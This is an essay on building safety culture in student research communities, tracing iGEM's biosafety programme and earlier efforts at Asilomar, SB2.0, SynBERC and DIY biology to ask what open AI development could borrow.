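# Building safety culture in student-driven research communities, from iGEM to open AI development

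## What safety culture means and which communities are compared

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) is a yearly contest in synthetic biology, the field that treats genes and cells as engineering components. Teams of high school and university students design a biological system, build it in a laboratory and present it to judges. Because thousands of beginners take part every year, iGEM also runs a safety programme. Teams fill in forms about their organisms and methods, specialists review the projects that need extra caution, and students get training. The programme covers biosafety (protection against accidents with biological material) and biosecurity (protection against deliberate misuse of biological material, knowledge or tools).

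Students and volunteers also build AI systems at weekend hackathons, in university computing labs, and in online projects that release models for anyone to download. Most of these groups have nobody whose job is to consider what could go wrong with a project. Whether they could borrow from iGEM depends on which parts of its programme changed how students behave, and on how much those parts rely on a laboratory setting.

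### Safety culture and compliance

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in 1986 in a report on the Chernobyl accident. People used the term for some years without agreeing on its meaning. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes plant safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance".

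The group divided safety culture into a framework that management provides (policies, defined duties, training, audits) and the way staff respond to it. It added that good practices are not enough "if applied mechanically", so culture requires more than compliance. Compliance means doing what a rule requires, such as ticking the box for a completed risk assessment, and an outsider can usually check it from the paperwork. Culture shows in what a student does on a Sunday evening about an unlabelled tube that no form mentions. Students and volunteers have no plant and not much management, so a plainer definition of safety culture works better for them: the shared habits that lead people to notice, report and manage risks even when nobody is checking.

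Forms are still useful. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wrote in the foreword to *INSAG-15* (2002) that formal systems are essential and that winning the workforce's commitment matters equally. The two are harder to tell apart from outside. INSAG-4 anticipates that everyone in the industry will answer "But this is what we do already", so it includes a long set of questions for self-examination.

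James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in complex organisations, thought the definition specified an ideal and no way of reaching it. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, offered a list of parts instead:

- A *reporting culture*, in which people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses. A near miss is an event that did no harm but showed that a safeguard had failed.
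- A *just culture*, in which people trust that an honest report will not bring punishment, and also know which conduct will.
- A *flexible culture*, in which control can pass in a crisis to whoever on the spot knows the task best, whatever their rank.
- A *learning culture*, in which the organisation draws the right conclusions from its reports and carries out the reforms they call for.

Together these produce what Reason called an informed culture, where the people running a system know its current weak points. The parts depend on each other, and reporting depends especially on justice. Reason's main evidence came from aviation. Under a scheme run by NASA, a pilot who breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Reports rose from about 400 a month to more than 2,000. At British Airways, which promised to discipline reporters only in rare cases,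 reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, and the number rated severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. The growth in reports is decent evidence that protection from punishment gets people to report. The fall in serious events is weaker evidence that reporting made flying safer, since the airline rated its own reports and other things changed in those years.

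Reason drew five conditions for good reporting from these schemes: protection from discipline as far as practicable, confidentiality, separation of those who collect reports from those who punish, quick and useful feedback, and a form that is easy to fill in. A student contest has trouble meeting the third condition because the organisation that receives the safety form also awards the medals.

There is an older argument about whether anyone can build a culture on purpose. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, distinguished what an organisation *is* (its members' beliefs) from what it *has* (its practices and controls). In Reason's view, persuasion rarely changes adults' beliefs, but practices are easier to change, and people who act a certain way for long enough may come to think that way. That is the best argument for making students fill in safety forms. However, practices shape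 habits towards whatever is rewarded, and the same article includes an example of the danger. In the Victorian navy, captains won promotion by keeping a gleaming ship, and crews polished the watertight doors until they no longer kept out water.

### How an iGEM season runs

iGEM began in 2003 as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students designed DNA to make cells blink. The modern season, as Daumiller, de Ancos Jimeno and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting report*, describe it, takes most of a year. Teams choose and design a project in spring, do the laboratory work in summer, and spend the autumn writing it up on a public website, the team's wiki. They then present it at the Grand Jamboree in Paris. iGEM gives each team a kit of standard genetic parts and access to DNA synthesis through partner companies. In return each team has to build, use or improve parts in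 a shared registry, so one year's work becomes the next year's raw material.

Adults supervise the work throughout. *Ten simple rules for building an enthusiastic iGEM team* (Garcia Morales, Savelkoul and colleagues, 2022) draws on ten years of teams at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. A kick-off meeting there attracts 20 to 40 students, of whom 10 to 12 join the team, and doctoral students and postdocs supervise them. A project takes three to nine months, and some students count it as their thesis. The Wageningen supervisors consider the crucial team roles to be captain, secretary, treasurer, and coordinator for outreach and human practices (iGEM's name for work on how a project and the world affect each other), and they do not list a safety officer.

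iGEM had 5 teams in 2004 and 353 in 2019, fell to 249 in the pandemic year of 2020, and recovered to 397 teams with more than 8,000 participants in 2023. Its liaison officer, Yuhan Bao, presented these counts, which are iGEM's own, in *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*. For the Jamboree of 13 to 16 November 2026, Imtiaz (2026) reported over 430 teams in *QGEM wins gold medal in Paris for second year in a row*, and Universität Heidelberg (2026) reported more than 400. About 5,000 students took part, according to Salisbury in *Synthetic Biology's Global Competition Crowns Winners*. That is well below the 2023 participant count, probably because it includes only people who travelled to Paris.

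Turnover matters as much as size here. A nuclear plant can spend years building habits in the same staff, but nearly every iGEM team is new each spring. Culture can carry over only through the supervisors, the former participants who come back to help, and the rules and forms.

### Institutional review and the groups it misses

An iGEM team usually works in a host university's laboratory, where its research often also needs institutional review, which is approval by a standing committee of the university. Two kinds of committee are relevant here.

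A *biosafety committee* reviews work with engineered organisms, recombinant DNA and infectious agents. Its members assess what the organism is, how the experiment might change it, what level of containment the work needs, and whether the researchers have the training to do it. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health has long required institutions it funds for recombinant DNA research to have such a committee, with at least two members from outside the institution.

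An *institutional review board* (IRB) protects the people whom researchers study. It weighs the risks to participants, checks that they have given informed consent, and reviews how their private data is handled. Harm that someone might later do with the published results mostly falls outside its remit.

Each committee can therefore act only when an institution is responsible for the work and the work involves either biological material or a human subject. A weekend hackathon typically meets neither condition, and it would end before a committee that meets monthly could read the application. iGEM itself runs one, and Skenderovic's *The 2026 iGEM Startups BioHackathon* describes 330 people in 30 teams going from ideas to a pitch competition between 27 and 29 March. A volunteer model project may have contributors in a dozen countries and no common employer. A university computing lab does have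 an institution, often one with both committees, but training a model on text or code involves no organism and often nothing that an IRB would class as a human subject.

### Open-weight models, biological design tools and the novice

Comparisons of these communities often involve two kinds of AI system. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and a user can retrain a copy to remove the safeguards. A *biological design tool* is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. iGEM students already use these tools. Daumiller and colleagues report that the team from KU Leuven in Belgium used AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, to work out the shapes of two metal-binding proteins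 for a 2024 project on removing metals from polluted water.

Tools like these have mostly required expertise, because the user has to pick the right one, prepare the inputs, write scripts and interpret the output. General-purpose AI can now help with all of these tasks. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, treats this help as a main way AI could widen access to advanced biology. The brief describes its concerns as preliminary, and they rest largely on expert opinion.

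In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models (LLMs), which ran without their usual safety classifiers. Participants got safety training and a list of objectives, but no protocols or human guidance. The tasks ranged from pipetting through cell culture and molecular cloning to producing a virus. The researchers chose this sequence because the skills are dual-use, meaning that people learn them for good reasons but could also use them to do harm.

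Only four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference well within chance. The LLM group did slightly better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, which was just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. More of the LLM group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A post hoc pooled estimate of the gain on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with a range from a modest loss to a 2.6-fold gain. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

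The headline result is weaker than it sounds. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models also date from mid-2025, with GPT-5 arriving only in the last weeks, so the result is not an estimate for the models and agents that students use at the end of 2026. The step-by-step finding probably matters most for a student programme. Beginners often go to a supervisor because they are stuck at the start, and a student who gets past that point with a chatbot's help may be well into a project before anyone experienced looks at it.

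The trial also illustrates the limits of institutional review. An IRB approved the protocol and every amendment, but a separate advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered whether publishing the results might itself be risky. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board.

### Where laboratory and AI communities differ

The AI communities are less alike than the phrase "open AI development" suggests, and some share more with iGEM than others do.

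| Community | What the work produces | Typical length | Who takes part | Review already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGEM team | Engineered organisms and DNA parts | 3 to 9 months | Named students with supervisors | iGEM's own, often with a biosafety committee |
| AI hackathon | Code and demonstrations | A weekend | Registered entrants, often strangers to one another | Usually none |
| Open-weight project | Model files | Months, then open-ended reuse by others | Contributors who may use pseudonyms, and unknown downloaders | Usually none |
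| Academic AI lab | Models, datasets and papers | Months to years | Known staff and students | An IRB, if people are subjects |

A safety programme can check physical material at several points. Someone has to order the DNA, a company has to make and ship it, and the team needs a bench, an incubator and a freezer. At each point a person can ask a question, and if the answer is bad, someone can destroy the sample. A model file is so easy to copy that its developer has nearly all of their control before release. The contrast is not perfect, because a DNA sequence is also a file and iGEM teams publish theirs on purpose, although turning the file back into an organism still takes a laboratory. Training a large model also takes a great deal of rented hardware, which is something of a physical bottleneck, but adapting a model that someone else has released takes far less.

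A reviewer can do more when a project runs longer. iGEM's season starts in spring, so a specialist can read a team's plan, ask questions and request a safer organism before the team has grown anything. At a hackathon, the same exchange would have to happen before the event or during it. Lack of time doesn't excuse academic AI labs from this kind of review, since their projects run at least as long as iGEM's.

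The communities also differ in how much they know about their members. iGEM knows each team's members, their institution and the adults responsible for them, and it can withhold a medal. A contributor who works under a pseudonym can drop the name and return under another, which leaves few ways to enforce Reason's line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Anonymity also makes a report harder to follow up, because nobody can question a contributor who has left no way to be reached. Aviation reporting schemes rely on confidentiality instead. NASA's staff know who filed a report when it comes in, and they telephone the reporter, when they can ask what happened, before they remove the name.

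## How Asilomar, SynBERC and do-it-yourself biology tried to give rules force

A volunteer working under a pseudonym can ignore a safety rule without consequence, as can most people with no employer, grant or prize at stake. Biologists have faced this problem for fifty years. Several times they wrote rules for one another and then had to find someone who could enforce them. iGEM could eventually withhold medals, but earlier and neighbouring communities needed other means of enforcement.

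### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common laboratory bacterium might end up carrying something harmful. In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that most of it could go ahead with containment matched to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait.

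At that point the rule was a promise among colleagues, and a scientist who broke it risked little more than disapproval. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, then made compliance a condition of its grants. *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* (Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2020) dates these compliance measures to 1975 and describes them as enforced through funding restrictions. The formal NIH Guidelines followed in 1976.

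If a laboratory breaks the Guidelines, NIH can cut funding for the offending project and for other recombinant DNA research at the same institution. A university that takes NIH money for any such research has to apply the Guidelines to all of it, including privately funded projects. One careless laboratory can therefore cost others their grants, which gives a university a strong reason to run a biosafety committee and listen to it. Researchers also had evidence that NIH would act. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without the approval of the university's review board, and he lost NIH grants as a result.

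Scientists also accepted these terms because the alternatives looked worse. The best-known local restriction, a moratorium imposed by the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, came in 1976, more than a year after Asilomar. UCSF's *Scientists ponder human impacts synthetic biology* (2006) is therefore wrong, at least in that case, to present the meeting as a belated response to city bans. But it is right that biologists were negotiating under threat. Researchers who disliked filling in NIH's forms could see from Cambridge that a city council might impose a moratorium instead.

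NIH can enforce its rules only through its funding. Trump and colleagues point out that much synthetic biology now goes on without NIH funding, approval or even awareness, and that NIH does not oversee research in other countries. It is also hard to say how much harm the rules prevented. NIH began relaxing them within a few years because the early fears had come to look exaggerated. Still, the episode shows that a funder can get thousands of scientists to follow a procedure they might otherwise have skipped.

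The main criticism of Asilomar concerns who took part. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg praised the meeting for letting geneticists push research to its limits without endangering public health. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes this as a warning. It argues that scientists at Asilomar narrowed the questions to the risks they knew best, which limited the kinds of governance that anyone else could consider. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, similarly argues that the meeting's legacy lies more in its model of scientists governing themselves than in its particular rules.

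The critics are right that the agenda was narrow, since the organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. However, the narrowness probably also made the rules easier to enforce. A committee can check whether a laboratory has the right cabinet and whether its staff know how to use it, but would struggle to check whether a line of research is good for society. The narrow agenda left researchers with a working system for accidents and almost nothing for deliberate misuse, a gap that another meeting in California took up thirty years later.

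### A community vote at Berkeley

By 2006 companies were making DNA to order from sequences that customers sent over the internet. Synthetic Biology 2.0 (SB2.0), a conference at Berkeley on 20 to 22 May that year, drew more than 300 people. Two leaders of the field, the chemical engineer Jay Keasling and the bioengineer Drew Endy, wanted participants to do more than share results, and set aside the third day to "debate, vote and launch community initiatives". In *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity and Biosafety*, a page on the biologists' wiki OpenWetWare, they wrote that most ideas for improving security would need new laws or treaties, but that the community could carry out some of them by itself.

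Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at Berkeley's school of public policy, had spent three months with two colleagues looking for measures that a vote could put into effect and that most synthetic biologists would support. They interviewed more than two dozen of them and came back with six proposals, which OpenWetWare's *Synthetic Biology:SB2.0/Biosecurity resolutions* (2006) reproduces:

- Stop buying from any gene synthesis company that does not screen its orders by 1 January 2007.
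- Prepare better watch-lists for the companies that do screen.
- Set up a confidential hotline that gives free expert advice to anyone planning an "experiment of concern", including hobbyists with no committee to ask.
- Affirm that members have a duty to investigate dangerous behaviour and, if necessary, report it.
- Create a clearinghouse to track possible safety and security problems.
- Endorse research priorities for making the technology safer.

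Only the boycott carried a penalty, and it would have fallen on companies, not on biologists who kept using a cheap supplier that did no screening. People noticed this at a town hall meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a month before the conference. Natalie Kuldell asked who spoke for the community and how it would enforce its decisions or settle disputes. John Cumbers asked whether anyone could test compliance. Another question was what share of synthesis orders the community placed, which matters because a company can easily do without a few small customers. Maurer defended the standard well but did not answer Kuldell's question. He replied that most of the industry already followed the practices, and that the aim was to stop a few firms from gaining an advantage by skipping them.

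Kristala Jones Prather, an engineer at MIT, thought the hotline would duplicate the NIH committee that already advised on recombinant DNA. Endy suggested keeping the hotline for independent biologists, who had no such committee to turn to.

On 18 May a coalition of campaign groups, unions and scientists published an open letter telling the conference to drop self-governance. ETC Group's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006) counts 38 organisations, while *Policing ourselves* (2006), an editorial in *Nature*, counts 35. Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK argued that self-interested scientists could not be "judge and jury" of their own work, and called for public debate, regulation and policing. Jim Thomas of ETC Group objected that the researchers worried about "evildoers" and overlooked the chance that they might themselves fail to predict or control what they made. Thomas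 had a point about emphasis, since the boycott and the watch-lists concerned what outsiders might order. But the hotline and the duty to report would have covered researchers' own mistakes.

A week after the conference, Endy circulated a revised draft, OpenWetWare's *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology* (2006), with four resolutions. Signatories would support a working group on better screening software, the adoption of screening by all companies, and two sets of "ongoing and future discussions", one on responses to the technology's risks and the other on options for governing it. The draft reduced the boycott to encouragement to avoid suppliers that did not check their orders, and removed the deadline. It also dropped the hotline, the duty to report and the clearinghouse. Each attendee would decide whether to sign the final text.

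Reports of the outcome differ. According to a *New Scientist* article in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Stephen M. Maurer, J.D*, the biologists decided against a code of conduct but pledged to develop better tools for spotting dangerous orders. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported that they deferred the code under public pressure. That pressure can't be the whole explanation, because biologists were asking who would enforce the proposals weeks before the open letter. The campaigners had asked for regulation, but the draft offered more discussion of it instead.

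Maurer later turned to synthesis companies, which had more control than a conference of their customers because they could refuse orders. Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reports that he helped some of these companies recruit the rest of the industry to their own screening standard.

The duty to report might have been the most valuable of the lost proposals. Trump and colleagues recall He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first genome-edited babies in 2018. A few people knew about the experiment while it was under way, and none of them stopped it. A declaration might not have changed what they did. But people who suspect a colleague often want to know whether speaking up is their job, and adopting the duty in 2006 would have told synthetic biologists that it was.

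### The ethicists inside SynBERC

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), which also began in 2006, tried bringing critics into the laboratory. Keasling directed the centre, a coalition of laboratories led by Berkeley. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave it about $23.3 million and required it to include research on the ethical, security and social sides of its work. Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, led that research and called it Human Practices, a name iGEM also uses for something more modest.

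Rabinow's ambitions were larger. Since the Human Genome Project, ethicists had mostly studied the consequences of research that scientists had already planned, but Rabinow and a younger colleague, Gaymon Bennett, wanted to help shape the research from the start. Human Practices was one of the centre's four main lines of research, so on paper it had equal standing with the engineering. But neither side's account suggests that Rabinow could hold up an experiment or a budget.

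The arrangement broke down in public. *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a *New York Times* article by Jennifer Gollan reprinted by GMWatch, gives both sides of the dispute. Rabinow said that he had proposed practical ways to improve security and disaster preparedness in memos, papers and conversations with Keasling, and that the centre had largely ignored them. He resigned in July 2011, fed up with what he called the scientists' indifference to their "responsibility to larger society". Three of his doctoral students also left.

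Keasling replied that Rabinow had failed both to explain what he wanted to do and to carry it out. Kevin Costa, the centre's administrative director, said that Rabinow never produced a practical handbook that scientists or industry partners could understand. Companies in the project had also asked for advice on talking to the public in a disaster, which Costa said they never got. Rabinow replied that the work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

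The funder, NSF, took a position closer to Keasling's. In March 2010 it reported that parts of the security research seemed "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental", and recommended a change of leadership. Six months later Endy, already SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow. NSF's report explains much of the removal, although Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, calls it "mysterious and largely unexplained".

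The complaint about clarity has independent support from Andrew Balmer and Kate Bulpin, two social scientists who admired the project. In *Designing Human Practices*, their review of Rabinow and Bennett's book about it, they warn that the reader has to juggle difficult terms from several thinkers and should ideally know the group's earlier working papers too. The group's guiding principles were "emergence, flourishing and remediation", which would have given an engineer little help in deciding what to do about a particular strain in the freezer.

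The engineers also come across badly. Costa conceded that the security projects had no champion, and named Keasling and Rabinow among the people who might have been one. By this account, the scientists were waiting for Rabinow to lead, and he wanted them to show some enthusiasm first. Bennett (2011), in *Bio-fabrication*, admits that the first phase of Human Practices failed to meet the expectations of its own members, SynBERC and NSF. Bennett blames unequal authority and status, and habits that both biologists and social scientists had learned in their training.

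Bennett also describes trying again at the BIOFAB, a related facility for making standard genetic parts. Its directors wanted something "practical" from him but had no clear idea what. One of them said publicly that his contribution was to keep the bioengineers from "slipping into nerd rapture". Someone in that role can be welcome in a laboratory without changing what happens there.

SynBERC had no rule that a scientist could break. The centre had ethicists, as NSF required, but NSF did not require anyone to follow their advice, and the ethicists had written little of it in a form that anyone could follow. When NSF did use its power, it replaced the head of the ethics programme. The new head was one of the centre's engineers, which may have made the advice more usable but also made it less independent. Balmer and Bulpin report that after this failure Rabinow's name became shorthand for scientists'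 anxieties about working with social scientists, which made similar collaborations elsewhere harder to negotiate.

### Do-it-yourself biology

Do-it-yourself biology (DIYbio) had no body like the NSF to appeal to. Dev (2019) describes it as a decentralised movement of people, from high school students to scientists with PhDs, who do synthetic biology outside institutional or industrial laboratories. Many work in community labs, shared spaces that the public can join.

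In 2011 delegates from local do-it-yourself biology groups met in London and San Francisco and wrote two short codes of ethics, one for Europe and one for North America. Both commit members to safety, openness, education and peaceful purposes, and the European code adds accountability. Neither sets a penalty or names anyone to hear complaints, so someone who broke the code could expect other members to object on a mailing list.

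The movement had some reason to worry about the police. In 2004 federal agents investigated Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo who kept harmless bacteria at home, on suspicion of bioterrorism. He was then charged with fraud, and a judge did not dismiss the charges until 2008. The FBI then changed its approach. In August 2009 it held a meeting in San Francisco with the American Association for the Advancement of Science and two government departments. Lempinen's *FBI, AAAS Collaborate on Ambitious Outreach* describes this as the start of a series of conferences and informal meetings with researchers and community biology groups. Edward You, the agent in charge, said the aim was "to promote a culture of responsibility".

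Knowing an FBI agent by name helps a hobbyist when a neighbour calls the police about a home laboratory. It is less clear that hobbyists would tell the FBI about their own mistakes, because even a friendly agent works in law enforcement. James Reason's conditions for good reporting include separating the people who collect reports from those who punish.

The movement solved part of this with a service that had no policing role. From 2013, anyone could send a question to the website Ask a Biosafety Expert, where volunteer biosafety professionals replied. It gave the independent biologists Endy had in mind something close to the hotline that SB2.0 had dropped. It imposed no obligations, but a beginner could ask how to dispose of a culture. The *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*, which lab organisers and biosafety professionals wrote later, collects similar practical advice for people who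 run community labs and is roughly the document that Costa said SynBERC never got.

Community labs can also control who uses their space, which gives them a means of enforcement that the codes lack. Genspace, which opened in Brooklyn in 2010, uses only organisms in the lowest biosafety category. The organisers of such a lab can require training before newcomers start work, and they can ask careless members to leave. Members with nowhere else to work have a reason to comply, and organisers have a reason to enforce the rules because they could lose their lease and insurance after an accident.

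How much this matters depends on how many hobbyists use such labs. The Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, surveyed DIY biologists in 2013 and found that 92% worked in group spaces and only 8% exclusively at home. This is some evidence against the popular image of a lone biologist in a garage. But the survey was voluntary, and people who work alone and prefer not to be noticed are the least likely to respond.

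Do-it-yourself biology's codes of conduct could not stop people from experimenting on themselves. In 2017 the biohacker Jo Zayner self-injected DNA meant to edit muscle cells at a conference, in front of an audience. Zayner, whose company sold gene-editing kits, did not need a community lab's approval. Government had the legal authority to respond. The US Food and Drug Administration warned that selling gene therapy products for people to use on themselves was illegal, and California later required sellers of gene-editing kits to add a warning against self-administration.

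SynBioBeta, a trade publication, reports that most garage biologists are less controversial than Zayner and work on things like the genetics of kombucha. In the same article, the biosecurity specialist Tessa Alexanian says that most of them follow strict safety rules and have thought hard about how to set norms, and she wonders whether industry could learn from them. Hers is the impression of a sympathetic observer, and nobody seems to have measured it. It is plausible, though, because hobbyists know that one bad headline could lead to regulation of them all.

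### Does leverage explain the results?

| Case | Who wrote the rule | Source of leverage | What a breaker could lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar and NIH | Leading molecular biologists, then the funder | Research grants | Funding for the project and for colleagues' work | Became routine in US universities |
| SB2.0 | A policy team, for a community vote | Customers' spending | For a company, some orders; for a biologist, nothing | Softened to encouragement and further discussion |
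| SynBERC | Nobody wrote a usable one | NSF's grant to the centre | Nothing, for the engineers | The head of the ethics programme lost the post |
| DIYbio codes | Delegates from local groups | Reputation | Standing among other members | Widely known, but could not restrain self-experimenters |
| Community labs | Each lab's organisers | Access to a bench | Membership | Apparently good practice, with little measurement |

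One explanation for these results is that rules hold because of leverage, meaning that an identifiable person can take away something the rule-breaker wants, and that the quality of the text hardly matters. Asilomar and SB2.0 are the best pair of cases for testing this. In both, prominent scientists wrote rules for their own field and were criticized for leaving the public out. The SB2.0 proposals were reasonably specific, with a date and a named practice, but they collapsed within weeks. The Asilomar rules lasted because NIH made funding depend on following them. The comparison is imperfect because the SB2.0 biologists were asking for action by companies they did not control, while NIH was dealing with people who already depended on it.

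SynBERC suggests that leverage works only when a rule is clear enough for someone to notice a breach. NSF had more direct leverage over SynBERC than anyone had over the synthetic biologists at SB2.0, and it had written an ethics requirement into the grant, but the engineers still had nothing definite to comply with. NIH could enforce the Asilomar rules because a committee could look at a laboratory and decide whether it met them. If NSF had threatened to stop SynBERC's money until each laboratory adopted a preparedness plan, Rabinow and Keasling would have had to agree on what a plan was, and that agreement might have been the most useful contribution either of them made.

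The DNA synthesis companies are the opposite kind of counterexample. Trump and colleagues note that most of them screen customers and orders at their own expense, although no law requires it, because they stand to gain from public trust. Counting public trust as a form of leverage would make the theory impossible to disprove, since almost anything would then count. It is better to accept that some people follow a good rule without being made to. Many DIY biologists probably do so as well, but they lacked someone to ask and a handbook to read.

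Those methods did not reach the people who saw no reason to cooperate. These were the synthesis companies that saved money by not screening in 2006, and Zayner in 2017. An organiser who expects mostly willing participants can do a lot with clear instructions and quick answers to questions. To influence unwilling participants, the organiser needs control over something they want, and has to decide what that is before the work starts, because a biologist who already has a bench, a kit and an audience no longer needs anything from the community.

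## Getting every iGEM team to take part

Students who spend a summer on iGEM usually hope to win a medal, and iGEM decides who gets one. Since 2008 the organisers have tied more and more safety work to medals and prizes, and eventually to staying in the competition. By 2011 every team had a safety section on its wiki, but it is less clear which incentives produced that result or how much the sections contained.

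### From four questions to two deadlines

iGEM set up its Safety and Security Committee, the volunteer panel that has the last word on safety questions, in 2007. A year later the organisers put four questions to every team, which iGEM's *Safety* (2008) lists. Would the project raise safety issues for researchers, the public or the environment? Did the institution have a biosafety group? What did that group think of the project? Did any of the team's new genetic parts raise safety issues? Teams could answer on their wiki, in their presentation or on their poster, and judges would take the answers into account.

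Every team that meets the criteria for an iGEM medal gets one, as the UH iGEM team explains in its strategy guide for the 2026 season. This makes medals a good place to attach a requirement, because even a weak team has a reason to comply, while a prize mostly motivates teams that think they can win it. iGEM has used prizes to reward unusually good safety work, with a Safety Commendation from 2010 and a formal Safety and Security Award from 2021. The University of Calgary won the award in 2025 with a biosensor for detecting viruses, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026).

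Human practices became more important to medals over the same period. iGEM's *Judging/Judging Criteria* (2008) listed a new approach to an issue such as safety, security or ethics as one of four optional routes to gold. In *Biology Without Borders* (2020), Todd Kuiken, a long-standing member of the safety committee, describes the much stricter criteria in place a decade later. A bronze team had to document where its idea came from, and a silver team had to investigate at least one human practices issue in its own project. A team that wanted to use this work for gold had to show how conversations with people outside the laboratory had changed the project, which made it harder to qualify with an essay written in the last week.

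The safety questions turned into forms. iGEM's *Safety* (2013) required every team to email a completed form by 30 August, and software teams had their own form even though they might never touch an organism. iGEM's *Competition/Deliverables/Safety Forms* (2021) set two deadlines, 25 June for a first version, around the time most teams moved from planning to laboratory work, and 1 October for the final version. iGEM encouraged students to write the answers themselves, but the principal investigator, the senior academic responsible for the team, had to sign the final version. The signature probably matters more than it seems to, because the students will be gone next year, while the academic may want to enter another team and has to go on working with the university's biosafety staff.

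iGEM's *Rules of Conduct* (2019) lists the penalties, which go up to ineligibility for awards and disqualification. The safety committee can also refer a team to a second panel that deals with misconduct. Kuiken adds that the committee may reinstate a disqualified team that has changed its project to comply. Reinstatement makes the threat more usable, since an organiser would hesitate to end a student's summer over a mistake that the team could fix in a week.

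### Why participation rose

iGEM published a history of its safety work in 2023, *20 years of Advancing Biosafety and Biosecurity at iGEM*, which gives the share of teams with a safety section on their wiki. It was 16% in 2008, 74% in 2009, 82% in 2010 and 100% in 2011. The history cites a study by Zheng-Jun Guan and colleagues for the first figure.

According to the same history, answering the safety questions became a condition for any medal or grand prize in 2008, but the archived medal criteria from that year do not include it. A bronze medal required a project summary, a wiki description, a poster, a talk and a new genetic part, and safety came up only in a request to add "any relevant safety notes" to the part's entry. On its 2008 safety page, iGEM also "asked" teams to answer the questions and did not mention medals. iGEM may have announced the condition elsewhere or later in the season,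 but it is at least as likely that the history gives too early a date. If the history is right, five teams in six apparently ignored a condition for winning a medal, which would be discouraging for anyone hoping to copy the method.

The 16% probably also understates compliance, because a team that answered on its poster had done what iGEM asked. Some of the rise in 2009 may therefore reflect teams moving their answers to the wiki.

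The commendation began in 2010 and the first formal screening of projects in 2011, so neither can explain the jump of 58 percentage points in 2009, though they could have contributed to the last 26 points. A compulsory judging form came early enough to contribute to the 2009 jump. iGEM's *Judging* (2009), a draft page, said teams would have to list their accomplishments against the judging criteria. If the form mentioned safety, it would have reminded every team of a question that was easy to miss on a separate page. Imitation probably helped too. The 2008 criteria recommended earlier teams' wikis as models, so once some teams had a safety section, the next year's teams could copy the idea.

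Reminders from headquarters also worked on at least one team. In *Safety questions from iGEM Uppsala 2010* (2011), a member of the Uppsala University team recalls that they forgot to submit their answers until iGEM told them. Within hours of the message, four of them had written the answers, staying up until three in the morning in a Cambridge hotel room. The team was not penalised and still got a bronze medal "for breaking one of the easiest iGEM rules". This is one anecdote, but it suggests that an organiser who keeps a list of missing forms and chases each one may get most of the benefit of a sanction without using it.

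iGEM's *Safety* (2012) told teams to put their answers on their wiki's safety page. If teams already had such a page to fill in in 2011, that could explain part of the final rise to 100%.

### What the teams wrote

The Uppsala students usefully reported that they worked with a well-studied, harmless strain under supervision and sterilised their waste. But when iGEM asked about a local biosafety group, they replied that the university had a bioethics group, that one of their advisors had taken its course, and that this advisor had approved every stage of the project. Nothing in the reply suggests that anyone in the group had looked at the project. The students wrote their answers after the laboratory work was over, too late to make the project safer. In a count of safety sections, they would rank the same as a team that had changed its design to reduce a risk.

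*Biosafety Considerations of Synthetic Biology in the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM)* (Guan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) found that more teams were reporting on safety and that the assessments had generally improved. It also found that "certain gaps" remained before iGEM could fully live up to its role as an educational competition.

iGEM's 2012 guidance asked for more than a general assurance. Teams had to list their organisms with the risk group of each, describe any safety training, and consider what would happen if containment failed or someone misused the work. The guidance also warned that iGEM's committee was no substitute for a university's own. One of its frequently asked questions was whether anyone actually read the answers. iGEM replied that committee members and graduate student screeners reviewed every safety page, and gave their names. Students have little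 reason to write carefully for nobody, so the reply may have improved the answers as much as the guidance did.

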